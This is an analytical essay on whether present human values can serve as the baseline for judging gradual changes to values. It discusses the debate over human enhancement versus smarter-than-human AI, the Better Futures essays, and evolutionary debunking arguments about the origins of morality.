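# Whether Present Human Values Can Serve as the Standard for Gradual Changes to Values

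## The question and the argument that raises it

Human values have changed throughout history and will keep changing through upbringing and culture, and perhaps before long through technologies that alter people directly. Some writers on AI and the future of humanity think such change is fairly safe if it comes in small steps. They reason that people's values are good now and that slightly different people will have slightly different values. This argument assumes that today's human values are good enough both to build on and to judge the results by. A dispute that began in late 2025, over whether humanity should enhance its own intelligence instead of building machines smarter than itself, made that assumption easy to see.

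In this dispute, values are the standards by which a person or group ranks outcomes and guides conduct over time. They differ from momentary preferences. A parent may want only for a baby's crying to stop, but still value the child's welfare and act on it. Alignment is the problem of making a powerful agent's values, or at least its conduct, fit the values or the welfare of the people it affects. The term comes from AI research, but both sides of the dispute also apply it to people.

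### The dispute over enhanced humans

On 30 November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge published an essay arguing that genetically enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI. He criticizes a plan in which laboratories would produce huge numbers of embryos, read their genomes, and select or edit them for intelligence. The resulting adults, far cleverer than anyone now alive, would then work on problems that defeat present researchers, including AI alignment. Millidge points out that a society doing this would hand them its intellectual and economic future, and so would need some assurance of their goodwill. He doubts that humans can be relied on for this, because they have selfish drives, clever sociopaths can scheme, and power tends to corrupt. Most of his argument, though, is about control. The developers of an AI know its learning algorithm, choose much of its training data and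 can monitor a good deal of its reasoning. They can also pause it, copy it, edit it or restore an earlier version. Nobody can do these things to a person. Each enhanced human would also be different, so success with one would guarantee little about the others, and an experiment in raising one would take about twenty years. The one advantage he grants is time to prepare, since he thinks the whole development is at least forty to fifty years away.

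Millidge also makes an argument about how values change over time, which bears directly on the assumption about the present. Today's values differ greatly from those of almost every earlier society, and those societies would see the modern world as a moral decline in many ways. Millidge sees no neutral way to check whether the change was progress, as people today may call it, and he expects the values of later humans, enhanced or not, to keep changing in the same way. Declaring in advance that whatever future humans come to value is right would also excuse an AI whose values had drifted.

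A reply appeared within about five months on LessWrong, a discussion forum for rationality and AI. Its author is Kaarel, who posts there as kh. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* is a list of reasons for making humans more capable, for at least the next hundred years, in preference to creating AIs smarter than humans. One item on the list is the continuity argument, which Kaarel gives in two versions. The collective version treats humanity as a single entity:

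1. It makes sense to speak of an entity's values, and those values are a more or less smooth function of how the entity is built.
2. Humanity, taken as one entity, currently has pretty good values.
3. Therefore a somewhat modified humanity, including a somewhat bioenhanced one, will still have pretty good values.

The individual version keeps the claim about smoothness and changes the rest:

1. It makes sense to speak of an entity's values, and those values are a more or less smooth function of how the entity is built.
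2. Individual humans who grow up in current human societies have pretty good values.
3. Therefore somewhat modified individuals who grow up in somewhat modified societies will still have pretty good values.

The claim about smooth functions, or the smoothness premise, is that a small change in what an agent or population is like produces only a small change in its values. The claim that present values are pretty good is the baseline premise, where the baseline is the set of values from which modification starts and against which later values are judged. Kaarel then draws a contrast with a future shaped by AI, which would depart much further from present humanity by any given date. It would also have departed further by the time it reached any given level of capability, so the contrast does not depend only on AI arriving sooner.

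Millidge and Kaarel partly answer different questions. Millidge asks how well anyone could correct the values of the new minds, while Kaarel asks how much correction they would need. If the continuity argument is sound, lack of control over enhanced humans is less worrying than Millidge suggests, because their values would need little correction to begin with. If the argument fails, his comparison is quite persuasive.

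Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a narrower position in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that humans come "pre-aligned" in a way that AIs do not, since the smartest people have the same basic prosocial motives as everyone else, and modestly enhanced people would keep essentially the same brain architecture and emotions. The enhancement they have in mind would take people one or two steps past Einstein or John von Neumann, with the aim of solving AI alignment. They think present researchers in that field cannot reliably tell a working solution from an attractive one, but that people enhanced to that level might notice their own errors well enough to succeed.

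Yudkowsky and Soares say that the humans to be enhanced must start out visibly altruistic, that their enhancement must go slowly, and that they must work in a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives. Even then, Yudkowsky and Soares call it reasonable to worry about a grab for power. Their first demand is to shut down the companies developing frontier AI, and they offer enhancement as the most promising of several things to try afterwards.

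Under these conditions, the plan depends less on the baseline premise. It relies on the values of a few altruists selected and placed in a good institution, so it could still work if humanity at large were a good deal worse. But those few would design a superintelligence, so a modest fault in their values could have very large effects. The condition about visible altruism is also hard to apply to genetic selection, which Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have in mind when they speak of genetically engineered supergeniuses. An embryo cannot show altruism, so the project could apply the condition when admitting adults, but not when deciding whom to create.

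### What the argument does and does not claim

Kaarel offers the continuity argument as a pro tanto consideration, meaning that it favours human enhancement over AI but other considerations may outweigh it. Kaarel also gives many other reasons to prefer enhancement. People know how to raise humans and have decent intuitions about what millions of Einsteins would be like. Human enhancement would go slowly, so people could think more about each step. Enhanced people would grow up in many different families, schools and nations, whereas a single laboratory might control the decisive AI. Kaarel does not weigh these reasons against the advantages of AI, and grants in a footnote that both paths may be bad. Neither refuting nor accepting the continuity argument would therefore settle whether enhancement is preferable.

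The continuity argument is easy to confuse with a neighbouring item, in which Kaarel imagines enhanced humans who found their own state, make the world outside uninhabitable and kill everyone else. Kaarel writes that this would be very bad but would still be a human future, which counts for a lot. On this view, a human future has worth regardless of how well the humans in it behave. The continuity argument doesn't depend on that view. It is a prediction that the modified humans would have good values, and the murderous state is a case in which the prediction has failed.

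Let *x*₀ stand for humanity as it is, *V*(*x*) for the values of a humanity built like *x*, and *G* for the set of values that count as pretty good. The baseline premise puts *V*(*x*₀) inside *G*, and the smoothness premise keeps *V*(*x*) near *V*(*x*₀) whenever *x* is near *x*₀. But *V*(*x*) could still fall outside *G* if *V*(*x*₀) is close to the edge, so the argument needs present values to be good by some margin. Even with that margin, the premises guarantee only that some sufficiently small modification is safe. They do not establish whether the modifications people actually propose, such as raising intelligence by several standard deviations, are small enough. Kaarel gives no numbers for any of this and relies on the word "somewhat" instead.

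One version can also be true while the other is false. Humanity as a whole might have decent values although many of its members do not, because the others restrain them. A commenter under Kaarel's reply argues along these lines that it would be fine if one enhanced human in a hundred were a psychopath, since the rest could deal with them, though the commenter thought ten in a hundred rather high. Conversely, most individuals might have decent values while humanity as a whole does not. Most individuals abhor killing, yet Kaarel concedes in a footnote that people and institutions do not treat slightly shortening a great many lives as a kind of killing, or even as extremely bad. Kaarel attributes this largely to a lack of understanding, but someone who looks only at what humanity does as a single entity might attribute it to humanity's values.

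Kaarel restates the argument with an image from archery. The processes that gave humans their values are arrows, and the target of right values is drawn largely around the place where the arrows landed, so shooting similar arrows in a similar way is a decent method of hitting it again. The image is helpful, but it raises a problem for the baseline premise. If right values are mostly whatever values humans turned out to have, humans could hardly have missed, and the premise is close to true by definition rather than something one finds out by looking at humanity. Kaarel stops short of that result by saying "largely", and elsewhere in the reply denies that anything goes and holds that careful reflection could lead humanity to better values than it has.

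### Gradual modification and value drift

Gradual modification is any series of small changes to a population or an agent that may alter its values. Suppose that parents over several generations choose among embryos by predicted intelligence. Each cohort may then also differ slightly from the last in temperament, though nobody selected for temperament. Culture can change values gradually too, as when each generation of parents hits its children somewhat less than the one before, until the grandchildren are shocked by a practice once considered a duty. Similarly, when a company retrains a language model every few months, starting each time from the previous version, each round slightly changes what the model will recommend or refuse.

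Building a new mind from scratch falls outside the definition. To illustrate the difference, Kaarel asks you to imagine having to replace yourself with something more intelligent. The replacement could be you after a course in linear algebra, you after gene therapy on a single variant that supports learning, or a novel mind produced by some training procedure. Kaarel thinks the novel mind is a much worse choice, at least for anyone with limited skill at making minds, and compares humanity's position to yours. A critic can accept the analogy and still ask whether changing yourself remains the better choice after a hundred courses of gene therapy.

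Value drift is a change in an agent's values that the agent did not choose for reasons it accepts. Someone who gives up meat after hearing arguments she finds convincing has changed her values without drifting. A campaigner who takes a comfortable job and finds ten years later that his old causes no longer move him has drifted, if he never decided that they mattered less. Gradual modification can produce either kind of change. *Value Drift*, an index of posts on LessWrong, the forum where Kaarel's reply appeared, has entries going back to October 2010. The contributors evidently disagree about whether drift is bad, since the titles include both "Understanding and avoiding value drift" and "Let Values Drift".

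### Starting point and yardstick

Present values can serve as a baseline in two ways. They can be a starting point, from which later values develop and which guides the first decisions about what to change. They can also be a standard for judging whether later values are good or bad. The continuity argument contains an unstated shift from one use to the other, but values can be suited to one use without being suited to both.

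A well-brought-up child of ten may be honest, loyal to friends, keen on fairness, and certain that adults who sit talking at a table all evening are wasting their lives. These values are an excellent starting point for growing up, but they would be a poor standard for the same person's life at forty, because anyone judging by them would undervalue much of what is good in it.

Kaarel holds something like this about humanity, in a note on radically alien futures that shares a thread with *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*. The note imagines people of today watching videos of a world in which humanity has spent a million years growing into "galaxy-beings". Much of it would look like nonsense to them. Kaarel thinks it would be a mistake to judge that world quickly, because judging it properly would require working through the decisions that led to it, with the arguments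 for each, and becoming clever enough to follow them. Yet Kaarel also wants humanity's own sense, culture and laws to guide development from here on, mainly because they are more likely than the alternatives to get things right. Present values are therefore the starting point, but people's present reactions to a future world are not the standard for judging it. The judgement of that world's inhabitants isn't automatically the standard either, since an observer who had done all the thinking might still conclude that their world had gone wrong.

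Millidge remarks that when people talk of giving human values to an AI, they mostly mean the ideals they profess and not the selfish wants they struggle against. Those ideals might make a good standard, but a programme of enhancement would start from whole people, including their selfish wants.

A single mind that is improving itself could build the standard for judging changes into the procedure. In notes on safe self-improvement, Kaarel suggests replacing small parts one at a time, keeping most of the structure, and leaving an earlier version of the mind to examine the modified one and undo the change if necessary. Kaarel adds that this works much better if the modified version stays honest with its examiner. But humanity has no stored copy of itself to consult. The people who approve the first steps of a long modification will be dead before it has gone very far, and their successors will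 judge it using values it has already affected.

### What remains to be settled

Calling values "pretty good" requires a standard and a tolerance, meaning how far values may fall short of the standard, or move away from it, before the result counts as bad. Choosing the standard poses a difficulty for the continuity argument. If present human values are the standard, the baseline premise has very little content, but if the standard comes from somewhere else, present values are not the final standard.

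The word "currently" is a further difficulty, because people in 1700 could have made the same argument for their own values. Evolution and history produced the values of both periods, and neither was aiming at goodness. Anyone who treats present values as special therefore needs to give a reason. "Humanity" covers several billion people who disagree with one another, and it is unclear whether they share one set of values or whose set would count. The evidence about those values is also mixed, since people often act against the values they profess, and their conduct may change once they hold great power or become much more intelligent.

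The smoothness premise raises the question of how much a small modification can alter. Another question is how small changes add up. Even if each of a hundred changes is within tolerance when compared with the one before, the result may be far outside it when compared with the start. If closeness to present values cannot distinguish good changes from bad over that distance, the standard will have to be something else, perhaps how each change came about.

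## What it would mean for present values to be good enough

Kaarel calls present human values "pretty good" without saying what would make them so. This could mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

### Four readings

One possibility is that human values are good by our own present standards, which is true if people who apply those standards to themselves approve of what they find. They needn't approve of everything. A jealous man can wish he cared less about his rivals, and a society can likewise disapprove of some of what it values. The values only have to be consistent enough for the people who hold them to endorse them on the whole.

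The claim might instead be that human values are good by a standard that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. This is true if humans care, more or less, about what is worth caring about. Approving of their own values doesn't make those values good in this sense, and a population that felt guilty and divided could still have mostly the right ones.

On a comparative reading, present values are good enough if they are better than the available alternatives, such as the values of earlier societies or of a mind built from scratch. They could meet this test and still be fairly bad. Much of Kaarel's case compares a modified humanity with a future shaped by AI. A comparison needs a standard too, but the choice of standard matters less, because very different standards can produce the same ranking. Kaarel's example of a terrible replacement for humanity is a machine that fills the world with some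 molecular squiggle. A Catholic, a utilitarian and a nationalist would all prefer present humanity to that, though they might never agree on whether present humanity is better than the humanity of 1900.

Finally, present values might be good enough that the people who hold them will notice and correct their faults. Whether they will depends a good deal on what motivates them. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how to improve the futures in which humanity survives, describes a woman called Alice who wants to do some particular thing, such as helping the poor, and believes that it is best. If that is all she wants, she will carry on after learning that something else would be better. If she also wants to do what is best, she will change course, and she may look for her mistakes before anyone points them out. Without this second motive, a population with excellent values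 could have little prospect of improving them, and could end up with worse values than a population that had the motive but started behind.

People need the freedom and time to act on what they learn, as well as the motive. MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those are. He suggests that in such a state the risk of extinction would be very low, many moral outlooks could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully, with many futures still open.

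A society that can correct its faults might also be good at finding those whose victims can speak up and bad at finding the rest. MacAskill observes that much of the progress against discrimination and cruelty happened because the people who suffered from them protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens can't do that, and humans slaughter some 200 million of them a day. Engineers may one day design digital minds that never complain. People whom a decision prevents from ever existing can't object to it either.

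### Testing values by their own lights

In Kaarel's archery image, the target is drawn largely around the arrows, which fits the own-lights reading best. One way to test it is to imagine an archer with different values.

A people of raiders might prize courage, loyalty to the band and cruelty to everyone outside it, and approve of these values after examining them. One of their philosophers could then use the continuity argument to conclude that somewhat stronger and cleverer raiders will have pretty good values too. This reasoning would be just as good as Kaarel's. If values count as good whenever the people who hold them approve of them, even terrible values can pass the test.

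Agents who would otherwise fail the test can also pass it by changing themselves. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) warn that future people could engineer their own and their offspring's preferences to be highly satisfied with circumstances far worse than they might have had. Such people would sincerely report that all was well.

The same difficulty affects anyone who looks back over history and sees it leading up to modern values. MacAskill uses an image from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which friends stand along a beach at sunset. Each sees the glints on the water form a straight line pointing at them, and might feel lucky to be standing in the right spot. Similarly, people who judge the past by modern values are using a standard that the past produced, so they would have seen history leading up to their own values whatever course it had taken. Their judgement may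 still be right, but the fact that they reach it is very weak evidence that it is.

Only the archery image's advice about method survives, and that advice restates the smoothness premise, which is as true of the raiders' arrows as of ours. On the own-lights reading, then, the conclusion of the continuity argument is only that somewhat modified people will have values somewhat like ours. Many people would welcome that, but it gives no new reassurance to anyone who doubted that resembling us was good.

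Kaarel's word "largely" allows that part of the standard for judging values existed before human values did. For instance, pain may be bad whoever feels it, and may have been bad before there were humans to care about it. Humans could have missed this older part of the standard, so how close their values come to it is a real question. The larger the older part is, the stronger the baseline premise is and the more evidence it needs. Kaarel doesn't say how large it is.

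### What "good" refers to

A defender of the own-lights reading can reply that the raiders are irrelevant because they do not mean what we mean by "good". A raider uses his word to apply his own standards rather than ours. His approval of cruelty is a fact about him, and it does not make cruelty good in the only sense of "good" that we have.

Philosophers would add that the word refers rigidly, meaning it picks out the same standards even when we talk about situations in which people hold different ones. Suppose a drug in the water supply made everyone on Earth love cruelty. Cruelty would still be bad, because we are describing the case using "bad" in its present sense.

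This reply explains why "good by our own lights" does not mean "anything goes", and why modified people could not make themselves good just by approving of themselves. Kaarel makes a similar point about the squiggles. If a machine that maximized them were likely to replace our society, that would not show that our society had truly valued making squiggles all along.

But it does not make the baseline premise informative. From 1889 to 1960, the metre was defined as the distance between two marks on a metal bar kept near Paris. Anyone who said during those years that the marks were a metre apart would have been right without measuring anything. If "good" means "in line with present human values", then "present human values are good" is true in the same way. It gives no reason to think that present values are a suitable standard.

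The reply also doesn't help in an argument with a raider, who can say the same about his own word. It even implies that the two sides don't really disagree, since each makes a true statement about a different set of standards. That is hard to believe when they are arguing about whether to burn a village.

The hardest question for the reply is who "we" are. If a planter in 1700 used "acceptable" for whatever met the standards of his own time and class, he may have spoken truly when he called slavery acceptable, and an abolitionist who contradicted him was only using the word in a different sense. The defender can avoid this result by saying that moral words refer to something deeper that the two men shared, perhaps including their standards for evidence and fair argument. The planter was then mistaken by standards he himself held. But people today could be mistaken in the same way, so the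 baseline premise is again a claim that could be false, and the standard is no longer present values as they stand.

### Whether present values can be mistaken

The scope for such mistakes depends on what makes moral claims true, which philosophers dispute. MacAskill defines moral realism as the view that there are objective facts about value which do not depend on what anyone thinks. A realist can hold that present values are badly mistaken even if every living person endorses them. For a realist, then, the baseline premise could be false, and accepting it requires some reason to believe that human values track the facts. Some philosophers think the evolutionary origin of those values removes that reason.

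Subjectivism is the view that something is good because some person or group has a favourable attitude towards it. In its simplest form, the attitudes that count are the ones people have now, so their basic values cannot be mistaken, though they can apply those values badly. A mother who wants her child to be healthy but refuses a vaccine because of a false rumour is wrong about the vaccine, but not wrong to value her child's health. Simple subjectivism makes the baseline premise certain, for the same reason that the metre bar near Paris was certain to be the right length. If the attitudes that count are a society's, the view also has the awkward result that someone who dissents from the society's basic values is always wrong at first, and becomes right if the society adopts her values.

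More careful subjectivists judge values by the attitudes people would have if they knew more and had thought harder. On this view, present values are mistaken wherever more knowledge and thought would change them. MacAskill uses a similar view to explain how people who reject moral realism can follow his argument. When he refers to the correct moral view, they can substitute the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection.

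Constructivism is the view that moral truths exist only as the results of a suitable procedure of reasoning. Constructivists disagree about how much the procedure itself commits people to. Some, following Kant, think that anyone who reasons about what to do is thereby committed to certain principles, such as respect for others who reason. On their view, the raiders have made a mistake. Others, closer to Hume, think that reasoning can only make an agent's existing values consistent and work out what they imply, so a thoroughly consistent raider might still be cruel. On either view, present people can be mistaken, since hardly any of them have completed the procedure.

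So a person doesn't have to be a realist to think that present values may be wrong. Only the simplest kind of subjectivism rules this out, at least for basic values. On any other view, anyone who wants to use present values as the final standard has to argue that they already match the facts, or the values that reflection or the right procedure would lead to. Such a match would be a remarkable coincidence, and Kaarel does not claim that it exists.

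MacAskill's translation, though, no longer guarantees a single standard that everyone either meets or misses, as objective moral facts would. If the standard is what each person would want after reflection, different people may end up with different standards, and it may be impossible to say that humanity as a whole has fallen short. MacAskill acknowledges in a note that a reader's view on moral realism might affect how narrow a target a very good future seems to be, and how likely people are to converge on it.

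### Two bars

Even if everyone agreed on a standard, they would still have to decide how far short of it would be good enough. People with present values would meet a low bar if they avoided extinction and any future worth roughly nothing or less. They would meet a high bar only if they reached a future close to the best that humanity could achieve.

Moorhouse and MacAskill define the high bar numerically, on a scale where extinction has a value of 0 and a "best feasible future" has a value of 1. A best feasible future is one that turns out as well as the luckiest one in ten thousand. A near-best future has a value above 0.9, and a mostly-great future has a value above 0.5. These values are defined by gambles, so a future has a value of 0.5 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a fair coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

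The distance between the bars may be very large. MacAskill illustrates this with figures he says are close to his own views. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and its future if it survives will be 10 per cent as good as it could be. Removing all risk to survival would then gain 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Raising the surviving futures to the best level would gain 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. If he is anywhere near right, present values could be fully good enough to avoid catastrophe and still leave most of the achievable value out of reach.

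Moorhouse and MacAskill also use the word "catastrophe" for something milder, which can cause confusion here. By a moral catastrophe they mean the loss of a large part of the value that a society could have had. They think the world is in one today, above all because tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery each year. They add that people with quite different outlooks would agree for their own reasons. Opponents of abortion would point to more than 70 million abortions a year, cosmopolitans to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, and many religious believers to the number of people who follow the wrong faith or none. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not claim that the present world is worse than extinction on any of these outlooks, so a society can be in a moral catastrophe and still clear the low bar. The people who make these complaints are applying values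 they hold now, which shows that someone can approve of their own values without approving of the world those values have helped to make.

### How one error can lose most of the value

It is natural to think that the high bar will be met without special effort once people are rich, safe and free. Moorhouse and MacAskill test this idea by describing a "common-sense utopia", a future with a hundred billion wonderfully happy people at any time. These people can do almost anything that harms nobody else, bargaining has replaced war, nature on Earth has recovered, and animals suffer very little. It sounds about as good as anyone could reasonably want.

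Moorhouse and MacAskill then look for ways such a society might still go badly wrong without its citizens noticing. It might contain vast numbers of digital minds that people own and use as they now do software. If those minds matter morally, most of the welfare at stake could be theirs, and most of it could be wasted. Giving them full rights could also be a mistake, because they might soon form a large majority of voters, and if there is something specially important about human values, almost everything worthwhile could be lost. Or the inhabitants might turn themselves into beings that feel constant bliss and do nothing else. That would be excellent if good experience is all that matters in a life, but an enormous loss if knowledge, friendship and achievement matter too. Questions like these often have no answer that is acceptable on every reasonable view.

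The main problem with present values is that they provide hardly any answers to such questions, rather than that they provide wrong ones. MacAskill notes that many people don't have views about them. A standard can be right about everything it covers and still leave out most of what will determine how the future goes.

To explain how one mistake could remove most of a future's value, Moorhouse and MacAskill propose that this value may be a product of several fairly independent factors, *V* = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₙ, with each factor between 0 and 1. If a future scores 0.9 on each of five factors, its value is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so it is mostly great. If one of those scores falls to 0.1, the average score drops only from 0.9 to 0.74, but the value drops to 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.07. The civilization then loses more than nine tenths of the value it could have had, even though it gets four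 of the five factors nearly right.

They also consider the case where each score is random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth 0.034, and one better than 99.9 per cent of them is worth about 0.48. If 0.48 is taken as the value of the best feasible future, a mostly-great future must be worth at least 0.24, and fewer than one future in fifty is.

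One mistake they list is using present values as a fixed standard: a society might succeed in preserving characteristically "early 21st century human" values, and so miss vast amounts of progress that sustained reflection would have brought. They also warn of the opposite danger, that values lose their connection to human values altogether and drift until they are worthless. Keeping close to present values protects against this second danger, but at the risk of missing that progress.

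### Objections to the argument

The random scores can't count as evidence against the baseline premise. Anyone who thinks present values are good will deny that a future guided by them is as likely to score near 0 as near 1 on something important. If each of the five scores fell somewhere between 0.8 and 1, the average future would be worth about 0.59. The model shows how much depends on every factor, but it doesn't show how well people with present values would do on each of them.

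The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, which matter most for the low bar. It multiplies positive numbers, so the result is never negative. In the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, Moorhouse agrees that the series does not discuss negative futures. He says he and MacAskill left them out to keep the argument focused, not because they think such futures are very unlikely or worth ignoring.

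The researcher Carl Shulman published a different objection in August 2025, in a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* by MacAskill and finm (2025), a summary of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum ("finm" is Moorhouse). Shulman argues that if value is the product of very many factors, people who set out to improve the future will fix a few of them and still get numerous others wrong. They might raise the future's value from a ten-billionth of the best to a billionth, which would still be an extreme failure. He argues that far more is at stake in worlds where value is less fragile, and where wiser people with better ways of bargaining would get most things right as a matter of course. In those worlds, the important task is to prevent a disaster, such as a capricious permanent dictatorship, from interrupting a process that would otherwise succeed.

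MacAskill replied that this depends on the number of factors. He would agree if there were a hundred, but perhaps not if there were five, and he said people could aim at the worlds in which society has everything right except one thing. Moorhouse added that the outlook improves dramatically if the factors rise and fall together, even when none of them improves on average. The five-factor model is consistent with this, since the average future is worth 1/32 when the scores are independent and 1/6, more than five times as much, when all five are always equal.

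This exchange makes the fourth reading of "good enough" seem the most important. A general ability to notice and correct mistakes is the kind of thing that would make many factors rise together. If people with present values have this ability, their values could still lead to a very good outcome even if they are wrong about several important questions or don't address them. Without it, being right about most things may not help them much. So a programme of enhancement would do more harm by slightly weakening that ability than by slightly altering a particular opinion.

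A more basic objection is that the bar is too high. MacAskill and finm admit that their intuitions would strongly favour a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of a truly best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. On their scale, this means the utopia is worth more than 0.1, and many people would probably refuse the gamble even at much better odds. Someone who takes present values as the standard can reasonably treat this reaction as part of that standard, and conclude that the common-sense utopia is already close to the best.

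Moorhouse and MacAskill think the intuition is mistaken, because it is hard to find a systematic view of value that supports it. If value increases in proportion to resources, a perfect society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because humanity could affect roughly 20 billion galaxies. If value has an upper limit, and good and bad things count separately towards the total, a civilization spread across all those galaxies could fall short of mostly great because one part in 10²² of its resources went to something bad. The forgiving views place a fairly low limit on net value, the good minus the bad. On these views, a tiny shift in the balance of good and bad can move a future from worthless to near-best. They also tend to favour extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future outweighs a large chance of a wonderful one.

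In a comment on the forum summary, OscarD suggested multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that levels off as the population grows. MacAskill agreed that this avoids the sudden shift, but thought it would probably still make near-term extinction look like a good thing. His criticisms are serious, but they show only that every forgiving view has some ugly consequences. Demanding views have them too. For example, they imply that a tiny chance of a near-best future is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. MacAskill has also changed his estimate of how valuable the future would be if humanity survives, from less than 1 per cent of what it might be, to closer to 10 per cent, and later to between 5 and 10. The argument makes it unsafe to assume that people guided by present values would clear the high bar, but it does not show that they would fail.

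The evidence that matters, and the conclusion it can support, therefore differ from one reading to the next.

| Reading of "good enough" | Evidence that bears on it | Conclusion it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Good by our own lights | Whether people endorse their values when they examine them, and how far those values conflict with one another | Somewhat modified people will have values somewhat like ours, which may or may not be a good thing |
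| Good by a standard independent of us | Reasons to think that human values track moral facts | Somewhat modified people will also have good values, if present values are good by some margin and the change is small enough |
| Better than the available alternatives | Comparisons with particular rivals, especially where very different moral outlooks agree on the ranking | Modifying humanity is preferable to those rivals, though the result may clear neither bar |
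| Good enough to notice and correct their own faults | How people have corrected moral mistakes in the past, and whether they can do so when the victims cannot protest | Present values can serve as a starting point for as long as the ability to correct them survives, but not as the final standard |

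## Whether the origins of human values discredit them

Evolutionary debunking arguments use the causes of human values to challenge the moral realist's grounds for thinking that those values come close to the moral facts. Their conclusion is that people are not entitled to rely on those values.

### The argument in steps

FitzPatrick (2017), in *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy*, takes an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you learn that you believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo only because someone slipped you a pill that causes this belief. A lottery decided whether you got that pill or one that causes the belief that he won. Your belief happens to be true, but once you know about the pill, you should not be confident of it until you have looked at some history.

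Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, describes the general pattern. Some process explains why a person holds a belief, and the process is "off track", meaning that it doesn't tend to lead people to the truth about the matter. The belief is then unjustified unless something else supports it. For values, the argument goes like this:

1. Natural selection strongly influenced what human beings are inclined to value.
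2. It favoured whatever inclinations helped our ancestors leave more offspring, whether or not those inclinations were morally correct.
3. So if our values agree with the moral facts, that is luck.
4. We have no reason to think we were so lucky, so we are not justified in relying on our values.

The origins of our values do not show that those values are wrong. Kahane adds that explaining where a belief came from debunks it only if the explanation leaves no room for a process that does lead to the truth. For example, Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been more musical, but that is no reason to doubt relativity.

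### Street's dilemma

The best-known version is Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She points to judgements that turn up in very different cultures: that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, that we should return favours, and that we should shun or punish people who do deliberate harm. The opposite judgements are possible, but creatures who lived by them would have left few descendants. In her account, selection shaped crude tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, rather than moral opinions themselves, and these tendencies later influenced what people judged on reflection. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that circumstances called for killing another man's children, and human morality would look very different. She admits that the evolutionary details are speculative.

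A realist then has to say how selection is related to the moral facts. If there is no relation, values formed under the influence of selection might match those facts, but we shouldn't expect them to, just as we shouldn't expect a boat left to the wind and tides to reach Bermuda.

If evolution's influence on our values is related to moral facts, it has to be that our ancestors did better because they could perceive those facts. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. Ancestors who judged that they should care for their offspring did care for them, and so left more of them. This explanation works whether or not the judgement was true. It also covers the tendency to treat outsiders worse, which the realist can hardly explain as the perception of a truth. By contrast, nobody can explain why noticing predators helped our ancestors without mentioning that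 the predators were there. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) defends the realist by arguing that the three main objections to such a relation all fail. But the realist still has to explain how perceiving moral facts helped our ancestors in ways that their attitudes alone would not have.

Street thinks constructivists avoid this problem because they don't believe in truths about value that are independent of people's judgements and that selection could have led us to miss. On the version she sketches, a judgement about what a person has reason to do is true if that person would still hold it after testing all their judgements against one another and against the facts. Many of the judgements people start with came from selection, so it is no coincidence that the ones they end up with resemble those selection favoured.

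This defends present values against the charge of being off target, but it doesn't make them a standard for anyone else. The raiders who prize cruelty might pass the same test. People whose attitudes had been gradually modified would also have different reasons, so the standard for judging them would change too.

### Partiality to kin and to one's group

Biologists use Hamilton's rule to explain much of the favour animals show their relatives. A gene for helping relatives tends to spread when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the two animals are related, *b* is how many extra offspring the relative has because of the help, and *c* is how many fewer the helper has. For a child *r* is 1/2, and for a first cousin it is 1/8, so a gene for helping first cousins tends to spread when the cousin gains more than eight offspring for each one the helper loses. The rule does not depend on whether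 a cousin's life matters less than a child's.

Because selection can explain why partiality to kin is so strong and widespread, near-universal agreement is poor evidence that the partiality is right. Kahane quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who makes the same point about attitudes to time, that if we would all have an attitude even if it were unjustified, the fact that we all have it cannot show that it is justified. Parfit thought such an explanation only removed agreement as evidence. Kahane thinks it can also undermine the belief itself, because a belief that rests only on intuition may have no other support.

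Parental devotion and favouring one's own group both have evolutionary explanations, but parental devotion has more reasons to support it. A father can say that he puts his daughter first because she depends on him, he took responsibility for her, and children do better when some adult is devoted to them. An adoptive father can give the same reasons, even though he and his child may share no recent ancestor. Someone who favours strangers of his own nation over equally needy foreigners may find it harder to give a reason beyond their belonging to his group.

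Parents' devotion to their own children still needs restating before it can serve as a standard for the future. If each parent ranks futures by how well their own children do, two parents with the same value will rank the same futures differently. Restating the value as "It is good for children to have adults devoted to them" avoids this problem, but also moves it further from what natural selection favoured.

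Debunking partiality does not show what should replace it. The psychologist Joshua Greene suggests that faraway children may fail to move us only because our ancestors could not interact with people far away, and he finds it uncomfortable to defend our neglect of them once we know this. Kahane replies that evolution also explains why we care about anyone at all. He imagines a man who spends his days counting the blades of grass in his backyard. A critic could tell him that his backyard is nothing special and that he ought to count all the grass in the world, but if counting grass is pointless, he should stop. An argument for wider concern therefore needs a reason to think concern is worth having.

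### Dale and Saad on the values given to AI

Many technical proposals for AI alignment assume that AI should do what humans prefer, which is close to using present values as the baseline. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that anyone who chooses values for AI has to deal with debunking arguments, whether or not they are sound. For example, an engineer might have correct values but also misleading evidence that evolution discredits them. It seems wrong for her simply to carry on and build those values into a powerful system.

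Dale and Saad discuss several things an AI might be aligned with, and find that debunking matters to all of them:

- **Human preferences, actual or idealised.** People may want an AI to take account of the best evidence, including evidence about where their values came from.
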